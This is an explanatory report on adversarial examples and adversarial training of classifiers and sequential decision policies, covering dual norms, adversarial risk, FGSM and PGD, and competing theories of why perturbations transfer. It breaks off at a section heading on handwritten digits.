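# Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training as regularisation, from classifiers to policies that act over time

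## Basic terms: classifiers, policies, perturbations and regularisation

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, chosen within a stated limit to degrade the model's output as much as possible. In image recognition, a change too slight for a person to notice can make a model mislabel a picture that it had labelled correctly. An input that a model gets wrong because of such a perturbation is called an adversarial example. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed inputs as well as, or instead of, the original ones.

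Adversarial training began as a defence against attacks, but for some simple models it amounts to adding a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty is a form of regularisation, an old statistical technique used mostly to stop a model from fitting noise. Adversarial training might therefore also improve predictions on ordinary inputs, and many researchers have tried to find out when it does. Most of that work concerns classifiers, which make a single prediction for each input. A policy, such as the controller of a robot or a program that plays a video game, chooses one action after another, and it is less clear how much of the theory applies to policies.

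### A classifier and its loss

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input. Take a toy spam filter with two input features, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first, $x_1$, measures how much advertising vocabulary a message contains, and the second, $x_2$, how closely the message resembles the owner's past correspondence. The filter computes the score $3x_1 - 4x_2$ and marks the message as spam if the score is positive. The numbers 3 and −4 are its weights, written together as the vector $w = (3, -4)$. (A deep neural network has millions of weights or more, arranged in layers, and its score is no longer a straight-line function of the input.)

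A spam message with features (0.6, 0.3) scores 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, so the filter marks it as spam. Training the filter requires a finer measure than right or wrong, called the loss, which is small when the output is confidently right and grows as the output gets worse. A common choice is the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, where $s$ is the score and $y$ is +1 for spam and −1 for wanted mail. The spam message has a loss of 0.44. A wanted message with features (0.2, 0.5) scores −1.4 and has a loss of 0.22. If these two messages were the whole training set, the average loss would be 0.33, and ordinary training would adjust the weights to minimise it.

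The filter's owner cares about how well it handles future messages. Its expected loss on a new message is called the risk. Practitioners can't compute the risk because they don't know the distribution of messages, so they minimise the average loss on the training set and then estimate the risk on a test set kept out of training.

### Perturbation sets and the dual norm

A norm measures the size of a vector, so we need one to say whether a perturbation is small. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. For $w = (3, -4)$, these norms are 4, 5 and 7.

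A perturbation set contains every change the adversary may make, usually every change whose norm is at most a radius ε. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) calls ε the "adversarial budget". With two features, the ℓ∞ set is a square, since each feature may move independently by up to ε. The ℓ2 set with the same radius is the disc that fits inside that square. In an image, an ℓ∞ adversary can change every pixel at once by up to ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used ℓ∞ sets in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, but they wanted the set to capture which images look similar to people and thought better notions of similarity were still to be found.

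Suppose a spammer wants to get the message at (0.6, 0.3) past the filter and can move it within a radius of 0.1. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the best move is to lower $x_1$ by 0.1 and raise $x_2$ by 0.1. The score falls by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, from 0.6 to −0.1, and the message gets through. Under the ℓ2 limit, the overall change can have a length of at most 0.1, and the best move changes each feature in proportion to the size of its weight, lowering $x_1$ by 0.06 and raising $x_2$ by 0.08. The score falls by only 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, to 0.1, so the filter still catches the message.

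The two drops, 0.7 and 0.5, are 0.1 times the ℓ1 norm and 0.1 times the ℓ2 norm of the weights. This is no accident of the numbers. For any norm on perturbations, the dual norm of $w$ is the largest change in a linear output that a perturbation of norm one can cause:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} |w^\top \delta|.$$

An adversary with radius ε can therefore shift the score by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) states these facts and uses them to remove the adversary from the problem. The shift grows with the size of the weights, so training that limits it favours small weights.

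### Regularisation, in two senses

Statisticians also keep a model's weights small, but they do it to discourage the model from fitting the accidents of its training data along with the pattern. The textbook chapter *Generalization* calls this problem overfitting and the techniques that combat it regularisation.

Regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a label, has the two standard examples. Both start from the average squared error on the training data and add a penalty on the weights, with a constant λ that sets how heavily the penalty counts:

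$$\text{ridge: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - x_i^\top w)^2 + \lambda\|w\|_2^2, \qquad \text{lasso: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - x_i^\top w)^2 + \lambda\|w\|_1.$$

Suppose a model predicts the rent of a flat from its floor area and the storey it is on. If the two features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the average squared error could be $(w_1 - 3)^2 + (w_2 - 0.4)^2$ plus a constant. Without a penalty, the best weights are 3 for area and 0.4 for storey. Ridge regression with λ = 1 halves both, to 1.5 and 0.2. The lasso with λ = 1 subtracts 0.5 from each but stops at zero, which leaves 2.5 and 0, so the storey drops out of the model. Tibshirani (1996), who proposed the lasso, saw this as its advantage over ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but sets none of them to 0 and so "does not give an easily interpretable model".

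"Regularisation" has two meanings, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion. Formally, it is a penalty added to the training objective that favours some solutions over others. In practice, it is any change to training that lowers error on new data. Older work on neural networks used the word for the penalty term, but *Regularization for Deep Learning* (Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers, 2017) uses it for any supplementary technique intended to improve results on the test set. A well-known textbook definition also requires that the technique not be intended to lower training error. Kukačka and colleagues drop that condition because weight decay, a ridge-type penalty, lowered training error as well as test error in the image classifier AlexNet.

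Neither sense implies the other. If λ is raised to 6 in the rent example, the lasso sets both weights to zero, and the model predicts the same rent for a studio and a penthouse. This is regularisation in the formal sense, but it makes the predictions worse. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training and adds no penalty term to the objective, but people use it because it tends to help on new data. Kukačka and colleagues group training on adversarial examples close to dropout, among the methods that transform the data, except that an optimiser picks the transformation to maximise the network's error. A proof that adversarial training is equivalent to adding some penalty would show that it is regularisation in the formal sense, but not whether it lowers test error.

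### Adversarial risk

Ordinary risk averages the loss over inputs as they come. Adversarial risk first replaces each input by the worst input in its perturbation set and then takes the average. Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest adversarial risk, which makes it a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, where $S$ is the perturbation set, $L$ the loss and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$,

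$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging perturbation against a given model. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding parameters that minimise the average of these worst-case losses. The attacker moves second, so it can fit the perturbation to the parameters. Because the maximum is inside the average, each input gets its own worst perturbation, but one input in a thousand with a very high loss still has only a thousandth of the weight. If the only permitted perturbation is zero, adversarial risk equals ordinary risk.

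For the spam filter, an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.1 moves every score by 0.7 in the wrong direction. The loss rises from 0.44 to 0.74 on the spam message and from 0.22 to 0.40 on the wanted message, so the average loss rises from 0.33 to 0.57. On these two messages, the clean error (the share of mistakes on unperturbed inputs) is zero, and the robust error (the share of mistakes under attack) is one half.

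The scheme comes from robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) describes the field as representing uncertainty by a set instead of a probability distribution, and requiring a solution to work for every member of the set. Somebody has to choose that set. In the spam example, a radius of 0.1 lets the spammer change a few words. With a radius of 0.6, the spammer could rewrite the message until it was no longer an advertisement, and a filter that let it through would be right. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) avoids this problem by keeping ε small enough that the true label cannot change. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) instead defines adversarial perturbations to exclude any that change the label given by a reference classifier.

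There are other variants besides these two, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) begins by noting that the field has no universally agreed definition. One of its technical concerns is that if a classifier's decision region is an arbitrary Borel set (the usual class of sets to which probability theory assigns probabilities), the worst-case loss may not be measurable with respect to these sets, leaving the average in the formula undefined unless one uses a larger class of sets. The rest of this report uses the formula of Mądry and colleagues.

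For a linear score, the dual norm gives the inner maximum exactly. Neural networks have no such shortcut in general, so programmers search by following the gradient of the loss and keep the worst perturbation they find. If the search finds no harmful perturbation, the model may be robust, or, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, the search may have missed one. Adversarial training of networks therefore minimises an estimate of the worst-case loss that can be too low but never too high.

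### Policies, and errors that last

*Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (Radanović, Singla and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes learning to predict from learning to decide. The standard model for decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action.

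A toy example is a car with two states, in its lane or on the verge, and two actions, going straight or swerving. When the car is in the lane, going straight keeps it there and swerving puts it on the verge. When it is on the verge, either action gives it a one-in-four chance of being back in the lane at the next step. The reward is 1 for each step that starts in the lane and 0 for each step that starts on the verge.

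A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every observation (here the car simply observes its state). The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, a reward ten steps away is worth about a tenth of a reward now. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy. Values in different states depend on each other through the Bellman equation,

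$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $P$ the probability of the next state. In words, the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the car lands next.

If the car always goes straight, the equation for the lane is $V = 1 + 0.8V$, which gives a value of 5. For the verge it is $V = 0.8\,(0.25 \times 5 + 0.75V)$, which gives 2.5. The Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$. In the lane, going straight has a Q-value of 5 and swerving has a Q-value of 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.

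With two states this takes only arithmetic, but with camera images as input it requires training a network. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate the Q-value of every action, and its policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns the action probabilities directly. It raises the probabilities of actions that turned out better than expected and limits how much one update can change the policy.

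Suppose an adversary tampers with the car's camera and causes one swerve. The reward at that step is still 1, as it would have been if the car had driven straight, so a test that scored each decision by its immediate reward would miss the harm. The car loses 2 units of value, all of it during the later steps it takes to get off the verge. If the attack works on one in ten of the steps that the car spends in its lane, the car ends up on the verge for 29 per cent of all steps. An attack with the same success rate against a spam filter would make it misclassify one message in ten, without affecting how it classifies later messages.

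Adversarial risk is an average over a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$, so it doesn't account for how a policy's actions, including its errors, affect its later inputs. A perturbation that changes one action can therefore change what the policy sees next. The adversary may also have different powers. In the state-adversarial MDP, it alters only what the policy observes and leaves the true state unchanged, while in the robust MDP the rewards and transition probabilities are themselves uncertain. Does adversarial training still act as a penalty for policies, and does it still help when nobody is attacking?

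## How adversarial examples were found and how they are explained

### Evading spam and malware filters

Spammers were fooling classifiers years before anyone tried to fool an image recogniser. They disguised words that would identify their messages as spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. Researchers had studied such evasion formally since at least 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues published *Adversarial classification*. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) noted that the early methods applied only to linear classifiers and a few related types. Their attack works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, meaning that one can compute how the score responds to a small change in each feature.

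The attacker starts from a malicious file $x^0$ and looks for the version with the lowest maliciousness score $g$ within a set distance:

$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}.$$

The search takes a small step in the direction that lowers $g$ fastest, and repeats. If a step leaves the permitted region, the search moves back to the region's edge. Biggio and colleagues tried this on malicious-PDF detectors that count how often each keyword occurs in a file's internal structure. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, so they let the attacker add keywords but not remove any. One detector was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the training examples of both classes. With the alarm threshold set to flag 0.5 per cent of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious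 file past this detector.

In another test, the attacker didn't know the detector's weights. The attacker had only 100 sample files and the detector's labels for them, trained a substitute detector on those, and attacked the substitute. The real detector missed the resulting files almost as often as when the attacker knew its weights. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first, mainly because their scores were so flat far from the boundary that the search had no slope to follow. Many more attacks succeeded once the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files.

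### Changes too small to see

A PDF attack only has to keep the malware working, so nobody minds if the file looks odd. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that image classifiers fail under changes that a person can hardly see. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes the network $f$ output $l$:

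$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixels between black (0) and white (1). This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss on the label $l$, and adjusted the weighting to get the wrong label with as little distortion as they could.

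Most of the measurements in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as greyscale images of 28 × 28 (784) pixels. Two networks with two hidden layers each misclassified about 1.6 per cent of ordinary test digits. Reducing their accuracy to zero took an average distortion, measured as the root mean square change per pixel, of 0.058 for one and 0.065 for the other. For a linear classifier with weak weight decay, the figure was 0.062. Very strong weight decay raised it to 0.14, but also raised the test error from 7.4 to 20 per cent. On AlexNet, which classifies photographs, an average distortion of 0.0065 was enough, and the network labelled every altered picture shown in the paper as an ostrich.

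Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51 per cent of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

The altered digits also fooled networks that had not been used to make them, an effect researchers call transfer. The smaller of the two networks misclassified 20.3 per cent of the digits altered to fool the larger one, and the larger misclassified 6.6 per cent of those altered to fool the smaller. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than either set of perturbations, caused no errors in either network. To test whether transfer depends on shared training data, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves. They trained networks A and B, with different layer sizes, on one half, and network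 C, with the same layer sizes as A, on the other.

| Change to the test digits | Size per pixel | Error of B (same half as A) | Error of C (other half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made to fool A | 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made to fool A, then enlarged | 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations made for A transfer weakly to C, which misclassifies 5.9 per cent of the perturbed digits and about 2 per cent of unaltered ones. But these are the smallest perturbations that fool A, so they only just cross A's decision boundary. Enlarging them by about half raises C's error to 43 per cent. Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for this transfer, because C was not trained on any of A's training images.

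### Pockets

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the input space. These pockets would be too improbable to ever appear in a test set, but spread so densely that almost every image is close to one, as every real number is close to a rational number.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turns the analogy into a classifier. The classifier is meant to separate positive numbers from negative ones, but it labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier almost surely makes no errors on a random test, even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every input. This shows that such a classifier can exist, but it doesn't explain why training a network would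 produce one.

Within a year or so, the evidence went against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted an image of a digit steadily along an adversarial direction, recorded the network's scores, and found that the wrong labels held over long unbroken stretches. Transfer between networks is also hard to explain with pockets, because a second network would need them in the same places, and networks that misclassify the same adversarial example often agree on the wrong label.

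### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

The pocket idea blamed networks for being too irregular. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are too linear. As with the spam filter, an ℓ∞ adversary can shift a linear score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. If there are $n$ weights of average size $m$, the perturbation $\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$ changes the score by

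$$w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \|w\|_1 = \varepsilon m n.$$

The limit on each input stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the effect on the score grows with $n$.

Suppose a logistic classifier of MNIST digits has 784 weights, each of size 0.05, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.1. Changing one pixel moves the score by at most 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but changing all 784 can move it by 3.92. If the score started at 2, the attack lowers it to −1.92, and the probability the model assigns to the right label falls from 88 to 13 per cent. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The worst perturbation is 28 times as effective as a typical random one of the same size per pixel, which would explain why networks are so robust to noise.

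A neural network isn't linear, but over a short enough distance its loss $J$ nearly is:

$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta^\top \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y).$$

The right-hand side is a linear function of η, so the same reasoning applies, with the gradient in place of the weights. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the best choice is

$$\eta = \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

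Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas the earlier attack had to solve an optimisation problem for each. The method finds the exact worst perturbation for two-class logistic regression, but for a network the result depends on how accurate the linear approximation is.

They tested it on MNIST with ε = 0.25, a change that is easy to see but leaves the digits readable. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6 per cent error got 99 per cent of the altered digits wrong. A linear classifier of all ten digits got 99.9 per cent wrong. A maxout network, which is built from linear pieces, got 89.4 per cent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15 per cent wrong with ε = 0.1. These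 networks must be close to linear over such distances, or a single straight step would not work so well.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer in the same way. They proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, so perturbing inputs in a direction that causes errors in one network also causes errors in the others. They gave the maxout network's adversarial examples to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier chose the maxout network's wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3 per cent of the time. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a good part of transfer, but not all. They also ruled out the idea that adversarial examples are quirks of single networks that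 would average out, because an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1 per cent when they attacked it as a whole.

### Boundary tilting

A change of 3.92 is only large if the original score was small. In a bigger image the score also adds up over more pixels, and Tanay and Griffin argued that the ratio of the change to the score stays the same. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by about fifty. At both sizes, a linear SVM had an error rate of 2.7 per cent, and fooling it on 99 per cent of the digits took a root mean square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions did not help the attacker.

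That result probably depends on how they made the extra pixels. Enlarging an image repeats information it already has, so the contributions to the score add up in the same proportion as before. If the contributions of new pixels mostly cancelled, the original score would grow more slowly than the attacker's 3.92, and the argument from dimension would hold.

Tanay and Griffin's other counterexample, which is harder to dismiss, uses two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the noise and weigh the right half evenly. An attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half from black through grey to white, and by then the image belongs to the other class. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.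 They also noted that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, while those that fool deep networks on photographs look like faint noise.

They proposed that adversarial examples arise from the angle of the classifier's boundary. Images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, and they hardly vary along many directions in that space. The boundary can tilt along such a direction and come very close to all the real images without changing how it classifies any of them.

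Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs using two features. The first is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second is unrelated to species and is close to zero for every animal, with a standard deviation of 0.001. With weights (1, 0), the classifier is always right and each cat is at a distance of 1 from the boundary. With weights (1, 100), the second feature typically shifts the score by only 0.1, so the classifier is still right practically every time. But an attacker can now get a cat classified as a dog by lowering the second feature by about 0.01.

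Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt of the boundary to overfitting, which they showed in linear SVMs trained on the 3s and 7s. They measured the angle between each SVM's weights and those of a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average image. The angle was about 4 degrees with the heaviest regularisation and reached about 83 degrees with the lightest settings. At those lightest settings, the training error approached zero, the test error rose, and the perturbations shrank to faint noise like that which fools deep networks. The lowest test error came at intermediate levels of regularisation.

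On this account, regularisation should prevent adversarial examples, but it worked only when the penalty was applied to weights on the raw pixels. After the data were rescaled so that every direction had the same variance, the best SVM had a test error of 1.5 per cent, but perturbations of around $10^{-18}$ could fool it.

They only hypothesised that deep networks suffer from the same problem. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, further conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is evidence against overfitting as the main cause in deep networks. If a boundary tilts to fit chance patterns in one half of MNIST, a network trained on the other half should not be expected to have the same tilt. Yet many of the perturbations made for network A also fooled network C, which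 was trained on the other half.

### Features that predict the label but break easily

In a variant of the cats and dogs example, the second feature is +0.001 for every cat and −0.001 for every dog. The feature is still tiny, but it now predicts the species perfectly, so any training method that rewards accuracy will tend to use it. An attacker can still reverse its sign by changing it by 0.002.

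Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real image datasets are full of such signals. They define a feature as any function $f$ of the input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

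$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

The rescaled second feature of the cats and dogs scores 1 on the first measure but −1 on the second if the attacker may change it by 0.002, so it is useful but not robust.

In their main experiment, they took an image, say of a dog, and perturbed it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. Then they labelled it "cat" and put it in a new training set. To a person, the images in this set look mislabelled. They trained a new network on the set from scratch and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the network classified 63.3 per cent of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and training on the original data gives 95.3 per cent. The perturbations must therefore have carried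 information about real cats.

The perturbations might also have added faint traces of visible, robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that these traces could explain a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment rules out this explanation by giving every image of one class the same wrong label, so that all the dogs, for example, were labelled "cat". Because visible features now matched the wrong label, a network that relied on them would fail on almost every ordinary test image, but the network still got 43.7 per cent right.

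This account also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data should learn the same fragile signals. The researchers trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

The results don't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial perturbations that don't transfer to other networks. A new network trained on examples with these perturbations learns nothing useful.

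### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, try to separate perturbations that use features of the data from those that exploit a weakness of one particular network, which they call adversarial bugs. For each network they attack, they train four more copies from different random starting points. If a perturbation also changes the copies' outputs about as much as swapping in a real image of the other class would, they count it as using features of the data. If the copies' outputs hardly change, they count it as a bug.

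Crawford and colleagues checked the distinction between bugs and features by applying to adversarial examples the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the networks had met in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1 per cent of the time, while 85.7 per cent of examples made not to transfer went back to the correct label. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the weakest successful attacks were bugs, and beyond a certain radius most attacks used features. Crawford and colleagues add that bugs and features are probably two ends of a continuum. Their measure also assumes that copies of a network learn much the same boundary.

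Crawford and colleagues also weaken one of the earlier results. Ilyas and colleagues had used an adversarially trained network to build a training set meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with a radius of 8/255, the new network correctly classified 2.0 per cent of images under attack, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network. They conclude that the supposedly robust data still contained fragile features.

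Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a rival explanation based on the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one slightly activates others. This normally does little harm because few features are active at once. But if a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of fifty others, an attacker who activates each of the fifty by 0.1 raises that feature's activation by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, applied to the network's internal representation.

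In toy models that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units, Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by making the features rarer. Models with more superposition were mostly more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could not control superposition and could measure it only indirectly, but more robust versions of the network seem to have less of it.

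That finding has another possible explanation. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, and a network with fewer features to store needs less superposition. In an experiment on artificial data, where the researchers chose which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. If the same happens in ResNet18, this explanation fits the drop in superposition just as well, and only the toy-model results favour superposition as a cause.

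The two accounts still differ on where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues hold that it depends on the data and on the perturbations allowed. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each encodes it. Changing superposition in a real network while keeping the data fixed would help to decide between the accounts, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing that.

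The answer matters for regularisation, as a simple model analysed by Ilyas and colleagues helps to show. Two classes form Gaussian clouds with opposite means, and if the features are independent, the best classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance $v$. Features that hardly vary therefore get very large weights. Training against an ℓ2 adversary leaves the means alone but replaces each variance by

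$$v_r = \frac{v}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda} + \frac{v^2}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ is zero without an adversary and positive with one. With $1/\lambda = 0.01$, a variance of 1 becomes 1.02, and the feature's weight barely changes. A variance of 0.0001 becomes 0.011, and the weight falls by a factor of about 110. If the classes really do differ along that feature, the classifier has lost a good signal, and its clean error goes up. If they differ only by accident in the training sample, as in the overfitted SVMs, the large weight was fitting noise, and clean error should go down.

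## Adversarial training of classifiers and its effect on test error

In experiments, adversarial training has sometimes lowered clean error and sometimes raised it, and much depends on the details of the training.

### The training loop

Ordinary training takes a small batch of examples, computes how the loss changes with each parameter, moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch. Adversarial training first searches for a permitted perturbation of each input in the batch that raises the current network's loss, then computes the parameter update on the perturbed inputs with their original labels. It has to repeat the search each time an input comes up again, because the parameters have changed since the last one.

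Mądry and colleagues search by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. The method is called descent because increasing the loss is the same as descending its negative. For CIFAR-10, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, they allowed a radius of 8 and took seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point. A pixel with the value 100 might start at 103 and move to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to the limit of 108. If the gradient then changes sign because the other pixels have moved too, the following step lowers the pixel to 106, a correction that a one-step attack can't make.

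The parameter update treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Suppose the loss is θδ, with a single parameter θ and a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 2 the worst perturbation is δ = 1, and holding δ there gives a slope of 1, which is also the slope of |θ|. If a poor search returned δ = −0.5 instead, the slope would be −0.5, and the update would increase both θ and the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their losses have kinks and the search finds only approximate maxima. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss under attack still fell steadily.

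Each attack step costs about as much as an ordinary update, so training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as long.

### Why a weak attack gives false security

Training with the fast gradient sign method needs only one attack step and takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues compared it with PGD training on CIFAR-10, using the same network and a radius of 8/255.

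| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on one-step attacks looks almost immune to them, but it misclassifies every image attacked with PGD. It was also more accurate on images perturbed by the one-step attack than on clean ones, which should have raised suspicion. The attack computes each perturbation from the true label, so a network trained repeatedly on the same narrow kind of perturbation can learn to infer the label from it, an effect called label leaking.

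A one-step attack can also fail because of the shape of the network's loss. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at an image and rises gently to 0.2 at the right-hand edge of the permitted range, but has a peak of 3 to the left, past a small dip. The one-step attack follows the slope to the right-hand edge. Training on that point does not lower the peak, yet the network would seem safe in a test with the same attack. A search from several random starting points would probably land on the side of the peak and climb it.

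PGD can miss perturbations too. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The searches ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. But PGD greatly overestimated their own MNIST network's robustness to ℓ2 perturbations, and an attack that used only the network's decisions, not its gradients, was more effective. This was probably because the network's first layer had learned to threshold pixels. A threshold function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives the search no direction.

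Researchers now usually test defences with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which does not use gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein, who invented AutoAttack, re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that many robust accuracies had been overstated by more than ten percentage points.

One-step training has since come back into use, because adding random noise before the step often prevents the failure in the table. It can still fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step training with noise to ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. At three of the four radii, the one-step method's accuracy under attack was within about one percentage point of PGD training's, for example 22.7 against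 23.8 per cent under AutoAttack. At the largest radius, its accuracy fell to 0 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for PGD training.

### Lower test error on handwritten digits

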